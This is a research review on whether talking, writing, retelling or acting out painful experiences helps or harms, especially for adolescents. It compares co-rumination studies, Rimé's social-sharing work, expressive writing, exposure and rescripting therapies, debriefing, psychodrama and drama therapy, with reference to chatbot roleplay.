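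The evidence is a little stronger for anxiety. *Co-rumination cultivates anxiety* compared identical twins, who share their genes and usually their home, so neither can explain a difference between them. Differences in co-rumination between twins at age 12 predicted a widening difference in anxiety by age 13, but not a difference in depression. Something else in one twin's life, such as a bad year at school, could still have caused both the co-rumination and the anxiety.

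For some adolescents, the benefit of company may outweigh the harm of brooding together. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 young people with an average age of 14. Social anxiety predicted later depression, but co-rumination with online friends weakened that link among the most socially anxious. However, *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports that in pairs of friends who were already more depressed, support was associated with a relative rise in symptoms over time. The term "vulnerable" is therefore too broad to predict who will be harmed. A shy 14-year-old with nobody to talk to may need the opposite advice from a depressed 14-year-old whose best friend is also depressed.

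### Why people feel better without recovering

*Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) reports that 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief. People tell someone about nearly every emotional event, usually on the same day, and then tell others, though they talk somewhat less about shame and guilt. The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé calls this the social sharing of emotion.

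Rimé's group defined recovery as the drop in an emotion's strength between the event and its later recall. The group repeatedly found no link between how much people talked about an event and how much they recovered, which is evidence against the idea that talking discharges emotion. Events that people had kept secret were also no more upsetting to recall than events they had shared.

Intense events prompt more talk, which could hide a benefit of talking, so the group also ran experiments. In one, 127 students each interviewed someone about a recent bad experience, focusing on the facts, the feelings or the meaning of the event, or with no set focus. A week later, the kind of interview made no difference. But everyone had talked, so this experiment could only compare ways of talking.

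Emmanuelle Zech and Rimé's 2005 experiments had a better comparison, because some participants discussed an unemotional topic. According to the summary in Nils and Rimé's *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (2012), talking about an emotional event did not speed recovery, but participants who did so rated the session as more beneficial than the others did. They also said they understood the event better and felt closer to the listener.

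Rimé explains this by separating relief from recovery. An event stays upsetting as long as the person holds on to the goal it blocked, the belief about the world it contradicted, or their first interpretation of what happened. Suppose a boy's friends leave him out of a party and he concludes that nobody likes him. If he tells his sister and she says how awful that is, he feels cared for and takes this as a sign that he is getting over it, but he still thinks nobody likes him. In Rimé's account, the relief fades within hours, the hurt returns, and he needs to tell someone again.

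There is some evidence that relief can lead to entrenchment in this way. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of women who had been through a distressing episode. More than half were still talking about it three and six months later. How much they talked at the start predicted how much they talked at three months (0.34), and talking at three months predicted talking at six months more strongly (0.61). How far they had recovered predicted almost nothing. Rimé and colleagues conclude that the way the women talked kept the episode alive. A simpler explanation is that some people are consistently more talkative than others.

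Feeling less alone for an evening benefits a lonely teenager, but it is not the same as recovery.

### How the listener responds

Nils and Rimé tested this account directly. They showed 89 people (average age 20.5) a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child sexual exploitation, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling. Nils and Rimé randomly assigned each listener one of four ways to respond. Some listeners comforted the person with sympathy and understanding. Some reframed the film by pointing out, for example, that the footage had helped to change laws and that people also do a great deal of good. Others did both, and the rest stayed neutral and offered no opinion.

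After the conversation, the participants rated how upset they were on a scale from 1 to 10. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the film again and gave another rating. They also rated how much the conversation had helped, on a scale from 1 to 7. The loneliness scale runs from 20 to 100.

| What the listener offered | Upset after talking | Upset two days later | Loneliness after talking | How much the talk helped |
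|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 31.45 | 4.47 |
| Comfort and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 29.78 | 4.62 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 35.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 35.13 | 3.70 |

Two days later, people whose listener had reframed the film were about 1.4 points less upset than the others, an effect size of roughly 0.6. Comfort made no difference to how upset people were by then. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received comfort were more upset than those who had not (about 0.4), although they felt less lonely and closer to the listener. They also tended to think the conversation had helped more, but chance could explain that difference.

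Nils and Rimé's experiment shows that the listener's response changed how people felt two days later. It can't support their conclusion that simply putting an emotion into words makes it worse, because every participant put the emotion into words, including those with neutral listeners, and nobody rated their feelings between the film and the conversation. The listener who reframed the film also had unusually good news to offer, that the authorities had closed the cattle markets in it. A friend often has nothing comparable to say about a divorce or a death.

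An earlier experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues, which Nils and Rimé also describe, did include a group who stayed silent after watching an upsetting film. The other participants talked alone, talked to someone who supported their view of the film or talked to someone who challenged it. Only those whose listener challenged them recovered better than the silent group. In two older experiments, however, people who talked about a film coped better with seeing it again two days later than people who had only watched it. Talking may sometimes help without deliberate challenge, perhaps because some people rethink an event as they describe it.

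Written replies can work the same way. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) had people disclose a stressful event by either expressing their emotions or reappraising the event. Participants then received a reappraising message, a comforting message or no message. The reappraising message lowered distress among those who had expressed their emotions. People liked the comforting messages, but these did not lower distress. No message made a difference for people who had already reappraised the event, which is consistent with rethinking being what helps.

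Friends seldom respond this way. Rimé and colleagues report that listeners consistently assume the other person wants sympathy. They also cite an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users, in which those who offered comfort gained followers and those who tried to change how others saw things did not. Anyone who wants to be liked therefore has a reason to offer only comfort, as does a company that wants people to like its chatbot.

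### Self-distancing

People can also change how they see an event without a listener. Self-distancing means viewing one's own experience as an observer would. The psychologists Özlem Ayduk and Ethan Kross developed the idea to explain why thinking about a bad experience helps some people and hurts others. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* sets out their distinction between an immersed perspective, in which people replay the event through their own eyes, and a distanced one, in which they watch themselves from outside, refer to themselves as "he" or "she", or look back from the future.

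In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, participants in the immersed group pictured a frightening or infuriating event as if it were happening to them at that moment. Those in the distanced group mentally moved away from the event until it felt remote, and imagined their lives ten years later. Both groups then wrote about their thoughts for at least three minutes.

*Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* explains why this should matter. People who replay an event through their own eyes focus on what happened and how it felt, so they relive it, and strong emotion then interferes with their thinking. People who replay it as an observer notice more of the situation. A boy who replays a humiliation in the canteen feels his face burn again, but if he pictures the whole room, he may notice that most people were looking at their phones.

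In experiments, people who distance themselves usually report less negative emotion and less anger than people who stay immersed. According to *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes*, people who distance themselves while emotions are high also behave less aggressively. But Rimé and colleagues mention a study in which veterans who analysed a trauma from a distance had calmer bodily reactions but did not report feeling less emotional.

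Looking back from an imagined future lowers distress in adolescents too, at least in the short term. In *Reliability and Validity of a Temporal Distancing Emotion Regulation Task in Adolescence*, younger and older adolescents felt less distress when they took a near-future view than when they took no distance, and least when they took a distant-future view. Compared with no distance, the distant-future view lowered distress ratings by 1.07 points in the younger group and 1.91 in the older group. The drop may have been smaller in the younger group because younger adolescents find it harder to picture themselves years ahead. Participants rated their distress during the task, so these figures do not show whether the habit helps over weeks. Some participants may also have given lower ratings because the instructions seemed to invite them.

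Dark roleplay could encourage either an immersed perspective or an observer's. Users who play a thinly disguised version of themselves, in a scene that unfolds as they type, are doing something close to following the immersed instructions, while those who narrate a different character's troubles are closer to observers.

### Expressive writing

The American psychologist James Pennebaker began studying private writing experimentally in the 1980s. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* describes the classic procedure, in which participants write for 15 to 20 minutes on three consecutive days about their "deepest thoughts and feelings" on an important personal topic, without worrying about grammar. Some versions last four days. A control group writes about something trivial, and the researchers promise both groups confidentiality, according to *Changes in language use mediate expressive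 writing's benefits*.

This can look like venting on paper, and some of the early evidence fits that reading. In the first study, which Pennebaker published with Sandra Beall in 1986, writing about the facts of a trauma alone did not affect health, while writing about facts and feelings together did. But releasing pent-up feelings is only one possible explanation. *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* lists others, including that writers reorganise their thoughts, or that they get used to a memory by returning to it. (Therapists who have patients write trauma narratives rely on related ideas.)

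Joshua Smyth's early meta-analysis of 13 expressive writing studies found an impressive average effect of 0.47 (*The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors*). Later results were more mixed. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* counts three meta-analyses that support a benefit and three that found none. *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress* reports that the largest meta-analysis found average reductions in depression, anxiety and distress, while several others found little or no improvement in mental health.

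For a sad teenager, the most important doubts about expressive writing concern its effect on depression. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* describes a meta-analysis that found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms. The researchers who conducted it advised against considering brief, self-directed writing an effective way to reduce depression in physically healthy adults. Studies with more sessions and a more specific topic had larger effects, so the researchers recommended testing longer writing programmes directed by a counsellor.

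Instructions may explain some of the disagreement. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* found that outcomes improved when the instructions encouraged people to accept their emotions and when the writers engaged with the task. Culture may also matter. Lee, Kim and Lim (2023), in *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?*, analysed 29 Korean studies because people who are used to suppressing their emotions might respond differently to expressing them.

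In *Writing the Past, Present, and Future*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 285 adolescents in north-west China, averaging 14 years old, to six weeks of positive or neutral writing. Afterwards, the positive writers had better attitudes towards their past, present and future. This is encouraging for hopeful writing exercises, but we can infer little from it about teenagers who write about abuse or despair.

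Private writing also differs from conversation, so applying findings about one to the other is risky. Rimé and colleagues report that people use a much higher proportion of emotion words when they write privately than when they talk, and that in conversation they concentrate on giving the facts and convincing the listener. Messages typed to someone who replies fall somewhere in between.

### When expression helped

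People benefited most consistently when they reached a new interpretation of the event, whether on their own or at a listener's suggestion. In experiments that Rimé and colleagues review, thinking about a bad experience did the least to lower negative emotion, telling it as a story did more, and distraction did the most. Stories helped most when people told them in the past tense and included some positive emotion. Young people who told stories about events that had angered them also learned from doing so, and anger fell more steeply among those who felt they had learned more.

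Distraction did best on a measure of how people felt, but that measure doesn't show whether it changed what they believed about the event. Distraction may still be useful between friends. Rimé and colleagues report that friends who distracted each other or worked on the problem together regulated their bad feelings better than friends who co-ruminated. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* adds that co-rumination worsens girls' moods particularly when neither girl tries to move on to a solution or another subject. A friend can therefore listen to the whole story, as long as one of them eventually asks what to do about it or suggests going out.

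Timing probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. Nils and Rimé point out that people who have just been hurt tend to defend their first interpretation and want sympathy. They suggest offering comfort first and a different view later, once the person is ready to consider it. Their experiment did not test that order. Its listeners offered a different view of the film within minutes, with good results, but the participants had watched strangers suffer and had not been hurt themselves.

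Staying silent also carries risks. According to Rimé and colleagues, people who habitually suppress their emotions have more personal and social difficulties than people who express them. A teenager who stops confiding to avoid brooding may therefore continue to brood alone.

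## Retelling and rewriting trauma in therapy

Some therapists ask patients to return to their most painful memory and stay with it for up to 45 minutes. These patients usually have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which means they keep re-experiencing a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. In two trials, adolescents who revisited their memories this way improved more than those who had supportive counselling, even though the exercise sounds harmful for anyone who broods.

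Therapies that retell or rewrite trauma use structured reenactment, in which a person returns to a painful scene in memory, writing or action, with a goal, a guide, limits and an ending. The structure seems to matter, because people who recounted a terrible event just once, soon after it happened, were no less likely to develop PTSD than people who didn't recount it.

### Why returning to a painful memory can help

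One explanation comes from research on learned fear. If a tone repeatedly comes with an electric shock, the tone alone starts to cause fear. If the tone then keeps sounding without the shock, the fear fades. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, an overview of treatments, applies this to trauma. A memory can't injure anyone, but a patient who always pushes it away never learns this. In exposure therapy, the therapist helps the patient stay with the memory long enough to learn that the catastrophe they expect, such as panic that never ends, doesn't happen.

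A memory can also hurt because of what the person concluded at the time. *When the present visits the past* describes a therapy in which patients relive the worst moments to work out what those moments meant to them, then add what they know now, such as "I did not die" or "It was not my fault". A boy who survived a car crash knows he survived but may still react to the memory as if he were about to die.

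The two explanations overlap, since a patient who finds a memory bearable has learned something new about it. Both may also help explain why exposure differs from rumination. Patients in exposure therapy go through one event in detail, rather than asking why they feel so bad, and may come across something that contradicts the fear.

### Prolonged exposure

Prolonged exposure is a treatment built on repeatedly recounting the trauma. *Prolonged exposure therapy and supportive counselling for posttraumatic stress disorder in adolescents* (Rossouw, Yadin and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for 13- to 18-year-olds that takes 7 to 14 weekly one-hour sessions. Nurses delivered it in high schools around Cape Town.

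The first sessions are preparation. The counsellor explains the treatment to the adolescent and a parent or guardian, teaches a breathing exercise, asks about the event and describes common reactions to trauma. The counsellor then helps list and rank by difficulty the safe situations avoided by the adolescent, who practises entering them as homework.

The recounting begins only after this. The adolescent relives the memory for 15 to 45 minutes, aloud or in writing, then discusses the experience with the counsellor. They do this for two to five sessions, then spend another four to seven on the worst moments. The last sessions cover relapse prevention and include a final project, such as a collage about the trauma and the progress since.

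The counsellor measures symptoms at the start of every session. From the seventh session, treatment finishes once symptoms have fallen 70% from their starting level. Adolescents can contact the counsellor between sessions in a crisis. A supervisor discusses every case with the counsellor each week.

*Prolonged exposure vs supportive counseling for sexual abuse–related PTSD in adolescent girls* (Foa, McLean and colleagues, 2013), the best-known trial in this age group, randomly assigned 61 girls to up to 14 sessions of either prolonged exposure (31) or supportive counselling (30). In supportive counselling, the counsellor listened with empathy, encouraged the girl to talk about her feelings and expressed confidence that she could cope. According to MDedge's *Exposure therapy trumped supportive counseling for adolescent PTSD*, none of the girls in counselling described the trauma.

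With prolonged exposure, the average PTSD score fell from 27.3 to 6.7 on a 51-point scale, below the level for a diagnosis. With counselling, it fell from 29.4 to 16.1, which still counts as mild PTSD. *A scoping review investigating the use of exposure* gives a between-group effect size of 0.85 after treatment. The Carlat Report reports that 83% of the exposure group no longer met the criteria for PTSD, against 54% of the counselling group.

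Foa and colleagues estimated that the exposure group had improved by 7.5 points more than the counselling group by the end of treatment (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12.5), and that the difference was still 6.0 points a year later (1.6 to 10.4). The exposure group was also less depressed at both times.

Both groups had a trained adult, a series of sessions and a planned ending, so none of these can explain why exposure did better. Something in the trauma-focused part of the treatment must have helped, but that part included recounting the event, discussing it and entering avoided situations, and the trial did not test these separately. The girls in counselling also improved by about 13 points. Company and encouragement may have helped them, but without an untreated group, the trial can't rule out that they were recovering anyway.

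Rossouw and colleagues later compared the same two treatments in 63 adolescents. *Clinical Efficacy of Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that symptoms fell more with prolonged exposure, immediately after treatment and three and six months later. The nurses who delivered the treatments had only four days of initial training covering both, so the counsellor need not be an expert, at least under weekly supervision.

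According to MDedge, therapists have hesitated to use exposure with adolescents because they feared that it would make symptoms worse or that patients needed coping skills first. Foa's trial is fairly reassuring on this point, since 3 of the 31 girls in the exposure group dropped out (about 10%), compared with 5 of the 30 in counselling (about 17%).

The figures for adults are more worrying. *Evidence-based treatment for adult women with child abuse-related Complex PTSD* reports that in two studies directly comparing active treatments, an average of 40% of women dropped out of treatments with exposure and 18% dropped out of those without it. Some studies found that the women who left had more severe symptoms or trauma. Foa's trial also excluded actively suicidal girls, so it didn't test the treatment on the adolescents for whom a bad reaction would be most dangerous. A few patients may also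 have got worse while most improved, which average scores would not show.

### Trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy

Trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy (TF-CBT) also has young people retell what happened, but it spends longer on preparation and involves a parent or other caregiver throughout. In *Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Mannarino and Cohen (2017), who both helped develop the treatment, describe a first phase of skills for becoming more stable, a second in which the child tells and makes sense of the story, and a third for integration and closure.

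*Trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy with unaccompanied refugee minors* describes a usual course of 12 to 15 90-minute sessions, with parallel sessions for the child and the caregiver. The first four or so teach both about trauma and cover relaxation, managing emotions and noticing unhelpful thoughts.

Over about four more sessions, the child writes, draws or records an account of the trauma, called the trauma narrative. Unlike someone doing expressive writing, the child works on it with a therapist, who helps to revise beliefs such as "I should have stopped it". The child may then spend a session or two facing reminders of the event. Afterwards, the child shares the narrative with the caregiver, and they answer each other's questions. The final one or two sessions cover staying safe and coping in future.

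Esther Deblinger, who co-developed TF-CBT, and her colleagues tested whether the narrative is necessary. In *Trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy for children* (2011), they report a trial with 210 children aged 4 to 11 who had PTSD symptoms after sexual abuse. They randomly assigned each child to 8 or 16 sessions, with or without a narrative.

Scores improved across 14 measures after all four versions. The eight-session version with a narrative seemed to work best for the children's general anxiety and abuse-related fear, and it eased parents' distress about the abuse the most. But parents whose children had 16 sessions and no narrative reported the largest gains in parenting and the fewest behaviour problems. That could be because therapists who skipped the narrative had more time to work with parents on discipline and routines.

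*Trauma-Focused Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Children* (Mannarino, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) followed up 158 of the children 6 and 12 months after treatment. According to *Childhood Trauma and Exposure to Violence Interventions*, the gains had lasted whether or not the children had produced a narrative.

So the narrative probably helps with fear, but children can improve without it. This is evidence against the view that a young person must tell the story of a trauma to recover. It is weaker evidence against exposure as a treatment for adolescents, because these children were all under 12 and a 15-year-old may be able to do more with a narrative.

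### Imagery rescripting

Rescripting means changing what happens in a remembered or imagined scene to change its meaning. In imagery rescripting, patients knowingly imagine events that never happened, which makes it the closest of these treatments to fiction.

In *Imagery Rescripting*, Arntz (2025) describes a 12-session version of the technique for adults with childhood trauma. *Clinical Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Imagery Rescripting Only* describes a similar programme with 75-minute sessions, the first of which is for explaining the technique and listing the traumas. To rescript a memory, the patient imagines the event as if it were happening now and they were still a child. At the most difficult moment, which Arntz calls the "hotspot", someone steps into the scene, stops the threat and gives the child what they need, such as protection or comfort.

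For the first six sessions, the therapist enters the scene to help the child. In the last six, patients enter it as adults to help their younger selves, then experience the new version as the child. An earlier form of the treatment had patients do the rescripting from the start, but Arntz found that many, especially those with severe problems, could not. Some felt as helpless as they had in childhood, and others blamed or punished the child in the scene, which strengthened the meaning the treatment was supposed to change. Patients who rewrite a painful scene freely may therefore make it worse.

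Therapists using this version do not give patients recordings of the sessions to replay at home, and they need not discuss each scene at length afterwards, because Arntz expects the benefit to come mainly from the imagined experience. Patients also know that the rewritten scene is invented. Arntz maintains that their memory of the facts stays intact, though *When does imagery rescripting become a double edged sword* describes possible distortion as a question researchers are still investigating.

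*Efficacy of imagery rescripting in treating mental disorders associated with aversive memories* (Kip, Schoppe and colleagues, 2023) pooled 17 randomised trials with 908 patients who had PTSD, anxiety, depression or eating disorders. A positive effect size means rescripting did better than the comparison.

| Compared with | Trials | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No real treatment, usually a waiting list | 7 | 0.68 (0.18 to 1.18) |
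| Exposure, cognitive restructuring or EMDR | 11 | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) |

(Cognitive restructuring means questioning unhelpful beliefs. In EMDR, patients recall a trauma while making guided eye movements.)

On average, rescripting is clearly better than waiting, but the results varied so much that Kip and colleagues would expect the effect in a new setting to fall anywhere between −0.57 and 1.93. Follow-up averaged only about nine weeks. Boterhoven de Haan, Lee and colleagues (2020) concluded from their own trial that rescripting and EMDR were both effective for adults with PTSD from childhood trauma, and that few participants dropped out.

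The average patient in the pooled trials was almost 35, and far less research covers adolescents. In *Using Imagery Rescripting as an Early Intervention for Depression in Young People*, Pile, Smith and Lau (2021) adapted rescripting for 16- to 18-year-olds with high levels of depressive symptoms. The 37 who completed it brought images of failure, trouble with other people and family conflict. These are much closer to the everyday material of adolescent roleplay than most events in PTSD trials are.

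Rescripting is part of a brief treatment called IMAGINE, in which young people also practise recalling specific memories and picturing good events in the future. *Evaluating a brief imagery-based intervention for adolescent depression* reports a first randomised trial comparing IMAGINE with non-directive supportive sessions. Depression fell much further with IMAGINE (effect size 1.34 after treatment and 0.96 three months later). The trial retained 89% of participants, with no indication of harm.

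Those are very large effects for a small trial, and they may be smaller in a bigger one. Kip and colleagues calculated an effect of 0.88 for the same comparison from post-treatment scores. Because IMAGINE combines three techniques, the trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from rescripting. *Mental imagery in adolescent PTSD patients after child abuse* still called for researchers to develop and test versions suitable for adolescents with PTSD after abuse.

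### Psychological debriefing

In psychological debriefing, people recount a traumatic event in a single session soon afterwards to try to prevent PTSD. Some organisations made it compulsory after traumatic incidents.

*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) is a Cochrane systematic review of trials of individual debriefing. Debriefing did not reduce PTSD symptoms at any follow-up. At 6 to 13 months, people who had been debriefed had slightly more severe symptoms than those who had not, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). By three years the difference was 0.17 standard deviations and could be due to chance. Debriefing did not reduce depression or anxiety either.

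Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. The evidence that it fails to help is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm, which is weak because the confidence interval at 6 to 13 months only just excludes zero.

The results in children were similar. *Practitioner Review*, an overview of PTSD in young people, describes a trial by Paul Stallard and colleagues with 158 children and adolescents aged 7 to 18 who had been in road accidents. Within a month of the accident, half were to have a debriefing session and half a conversation about a neutral topic. According to *Early Interventions to Prevent Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in Youth*, the children in the debriefing sessions reconstructed the accident in detail, identified their thoughts, discussed their emotions and learned about normal reactions and ways to cope. Eight months later both groups had improved,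 and their PTSD symptoms did not differ significantly.

*Effectiveness of a single-session early psychological intervention for children* (Zehnder, Meuli and Landolt, 2010) tested a session held with a parent present about ten days after a road accident. Children aged 7 to 16 reconstructed the accident with drawings and toys, and the family learned about reactions to trauma. *Practitioner Review* reports that, in this trial of 99 participants, PTSD symptoms did not differ significantly between the session and standard care at two or six months.

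A few results are more hopeful. *Early psychological intervention in accidentally injured children ages 2–16* describes a meta-analysis of seven studies of early help for children, some of which used more than one session. It found no overall difference in PTSD diagnoses, but school-age children had less anxiety and arousal on average. Results varied widely between studies.

### Which parts of the structure matter

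Debriefing had a guide and at least some attempt to make sense of the event, so those two features are not enough by themselves. The treatments differ from debriefing in several ways.

| Element | Prolonged exposure | TF-CBT | Imagery rescripting | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Explanation, breathing exercise, list of avoided situations | About four sessions of coping skills | Explanation and list of traumas | No earlier sessions |
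| Dose | 7 to 14 sessions | 12 to 15 sessions | About 12 sessions | One session |
| Guide | Counsellor | Therapist, with a caregiver involved | Therapist, who also enters the scene | Session leader |
| New meaning | Discussion after each recounting | Revision of beliefs about the event | A changed scene | Discussion of thoughts and normal reactions |
| Ending | Review of progress and a final project | Shared narrative and plans for safety | Patients learn to rescript for themselves | End of the session |
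| Follow-up | Homework and weekly symptom checks | Further sessions after the narrative | Further sessions | None built in |

Debriefing may fail because it is brief, which is the most obvious difference, but it may also fail because it comes too early or includes people who don't need it. Rossouw and colleagues treated only adolescents whose symptoms had lasted at least three months, whereas debriefing reaches people within days or weeks. Many of those people would recover without help, so treating them can't show much benefit.

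Trials that vary only the number of sessions would be more informative. Deblinger's trial did this, and 16 sessions were not generally better than 8. But even its shortest version was eight times as long as a debriefing. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* summarises a Cochrane review that found some benefit from several early sessions, but with low certainty because of flaws in the trials.

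Preparation may help people stay in treatment. In the review of women with histories of child abuse, fewer dropped out of exposure when they had also learned to manage their emotions. But the review was comparing different studies, so the women may have differed in other ways. The girls in Foa's study rarely dropped out after fairly short preparation. None of the trials with adolescents gave two groups the same retelling and prepared only one.

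There is more evidence on whether therapy helps by giving trauma new meaning, but it conflicts. If a therapy works by changing beliefs, it should change them more than ordinary treatment does, and the extra change should account for the extra fall in symptoms. *Change in Post Traumatic Cognitions Mediates Treatment Effects* supports this explanation for TF-CBT, based on a trial with 156 young people whose average age was 15. *Changes in Traumatic Memories and Posttraumatic Cognitions Associate with PTSD Symptom Improvement* does not support it for narrative exposure therapy, in which patients build an account of their lives that includes the traumas. Young people with fewer negative beliefs after treatment had fewer symptoms, but the therapy did not change beliefs significantly more than the usual treatment did.

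Patients can also find a new meaning in a memory without changing what happens in it. In Kip and colleagues' comparisons, patients who rescript a memory do about as well as patients who go over it as it happened, so inventing a better outcome seems to be one of several ways to recover. When patients do rescript, the timing of the change matters. Arntz cites a laboratory study in which changing the scene at its most difficult moment worked much better than changing it earlier, before the harm began.

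The guide's contribution is harder to measure. Only one of Kip and colleagues' 17 trials tested a self-help version of rescripting, and neither Foa's trial nor Deblinger's had a group that did the same retelling alone. The best reason to think a guide matters is Arntz's experience with patients who became hostile toward the child in the scene, but this is a clinical observation, not an experiment.

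None of these trials removed only the ending or the follow-up. The most direct test would be to stop a session at the worst moment of a memory and send the patient home, which researchers are unlikely to do.

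## Acting out scenes in therapy and in play

Patients in exposure therapy and rescripting go over a scene in memory or imagination. In some other treatments, patients act out the scene with another person, which is the closest human parallel to roleplay with a chatbot. People in these treatments improve on average, but most of the studies are small and weak. The two strongest trials tested these treatments in adults who hear hostile voices. In both trials, the advantage over other care had shrunk about three months after treatment ended.

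### Psychodrama

The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno devised psychodrama in 1921. Patients act out events from their own lives, usually in a group, and speak to the people involved instead of describing them. The therapist is the director, and the patient whose story is acted out is the protagonist.

Suppose the protagonist is a girl whose friends have stopped saving her a seat at lunch. The session starts with a warm-up, in which the group talks or does short exercises until one member has a scene to work on. With the director's help, the girl arranges chairs as a canteen table, chooses other patients to play her friends and tells them what the friends usually say. Then she walks up to the table, and everyone acts as if the scene were happening now.

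The director can interrupt at any point. In role reversal, the girl changes places with one of the friends and answers as that friend, while another patient repeats her own words to her. In doubling, somebody stands beside her and says what she may be feeling but hasn't said, such as "I'm scared of eating alone", and she accepts the line or corrects it. She might then replay the scene with a different response. Afterwards everyone drops their parts for the sharing, in which the other patients tell her what the scene brought up from their own lives.

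*The effectiveness of psychodramatic techniques* (Kipper and Ritchie, 2003) combined 25 experiments and found a large average improvement, at least as big as the effect of about 0.50 commonly reported for group therapy. Role reversal and doubling worked best. Both bring in a point of view the protagonist had not expressed, which fits the evidence that people benefit from seeing an event differently. The experiments tested particular techniques, so they are weaker evidence about a full course of psychodrama.

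Later studies have not settled the matter, because so many of them are poor. Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal (2019), in *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research*, examined 31 studies published between 2007 and 2017. Only 12 assigned participants at random, and none of those had a low risk of bias on all six points the reviewers checked. Nine did not make clear how the random assignment worked, and five left out some of the results they should have reported. Most of the studies with a comparison group compared psychodrama with standard care or with nothing, so the benefit might have come from the company of a group and a therapist's attention. The reviewers also found no evidence-based explanation of why psychodrama works.

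A few of the trials involved adolescents. In one, 36 Turkish ninth-graders with aggression problems had psychodrama, cognitive behavioural therapy or neither. Both treatments reduced aggression, but cognitive behavioural therapy reduced it more. Acting out conflicts in a group did not make these students more aggressive, although a strict reading of the punching-bag experiment might suggest it would. In an American trial, 81 Latino immigrant adolescents had psychodrama or a support group. The two groups did not differ significantly at the end, but the psychodrama group was doing better a year later. However, more than a fifth of the participants had dropped out, and the researchers did not adjust for the missing data.

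The study whose participants most closely resemble the most vulnerable chatbot users followed 14 suicidal children and adolescents, averaging 15 years old, who had about 17 individual therapy sessions. They were functioning better 22 months later, but the study had no comparison group, and its author was also the therapist.

Two newer reviews seem to disagree. *Effectiveness of Drama-Based Therapies on Mental Health Outcomes* (Orkibi, Keisari and colleagues, 2023) pooled 30 controlled studies of psychodrama and drama therapy with 1,567 participants. The average effect was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.64), similar to other psychotherapies. *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* (Oliver, Grummitt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of people exposed to trauma or adversity and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

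Part of the difference is that the first review covers all kinds of mental health problems. For trauma, Oliver and colleagues found only three studies that compared PTSD symptoms between groups. All three reported a benefit, but one had 17 participants, who chose their own group, and reported no statistical tests. Four of the five comparisons for anxiety and both of those for depression showed no clear advantage. Nineteen of the 26 studies stopped measuring when the programme ended, so they provide no evidence about lasting relief.

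### Drama therapy and roleplaying games

Psychodrama resembles roleplay with a character based on a real person, such as the "fake friends" trio. Drama therapy is closer to dark fiction, because patients usually play invented characters or work through stories, masks and puppets. The idea is that someone who finds their own story unbearable may be able to explore the same feelings through a character. Modern psychodramatists also use imaginary material, so the two therapies overlap.

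*A systematic review of dramatherapy interventions used to alleviate emotional distress* (Keiller, Tjasink and colleagues, 2023) covers 15 papers on drama therapy for distressed young people aged about 8 to 18. Seven measured distress numerically, and only three of those had a control group. The largest improvements came from studies without one. For example, anxiety fell by 2.18 standard deviations among 11 teenagers who had drama therapy after a shooting at their school, but some of that fall probably reflects recovery over time.

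Averages from small groups can mislead. Four teenage girls at a British clinic had five sessions of drama therapy with mindfulness, and their anxiety and depression scores fell by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. But only one girl improved meaningfully, while two barely changed and one got very slightly worse.

The controlled trials had less impressive results. In one, 122 British pupils with an average age of 11 took either 12 weekly drama therapy sessions or extra lessons. Teachers' ratings of the drama group's emotional problems improved by 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the other group. The pupils' own ratings improved by only 0.25 after drama therapy. The raters knew who had received the therapy, which may have made the teachers more generous. But teachers see pupils in class every day and could have noticed real changes that the pupils did not.

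*Impact of community programming targeting newcomer youth settlement and mental wellbeing* reports the opposite pattern in a Canadian trial with 123 immigrant and refugee pupils aged 12 to 18. Their symptoms hardly changed after drama workshops, as rated by the teenagers (0.03) and their teachers (0.17). Yet the teenagers reported that their problems interfered much less with their lives (0.77), including their friendships and home life, though their teachers noticed no such change (0.02). If the teenagers were right, an activity can help someone live with distress without relieving it, and a symptom questionnaire would miss that benefit.

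Tabletop roleplaying games look even more like chatbot roleplay. In Dungeons & Dragons, a game master narrates the story and the other players each play a character they created, as *Social skills training with a tabletop role-playing game* explains. Therapists have used the game since at least 1994, when the psychiatrist Blackmon described treating a withdrawn 19-year-old. According to *Role-play Games (RPGs) for Mental Health (Why Not?)*, Blackmon came to see the young man's accounts of his games as almost a form of self-therapy.

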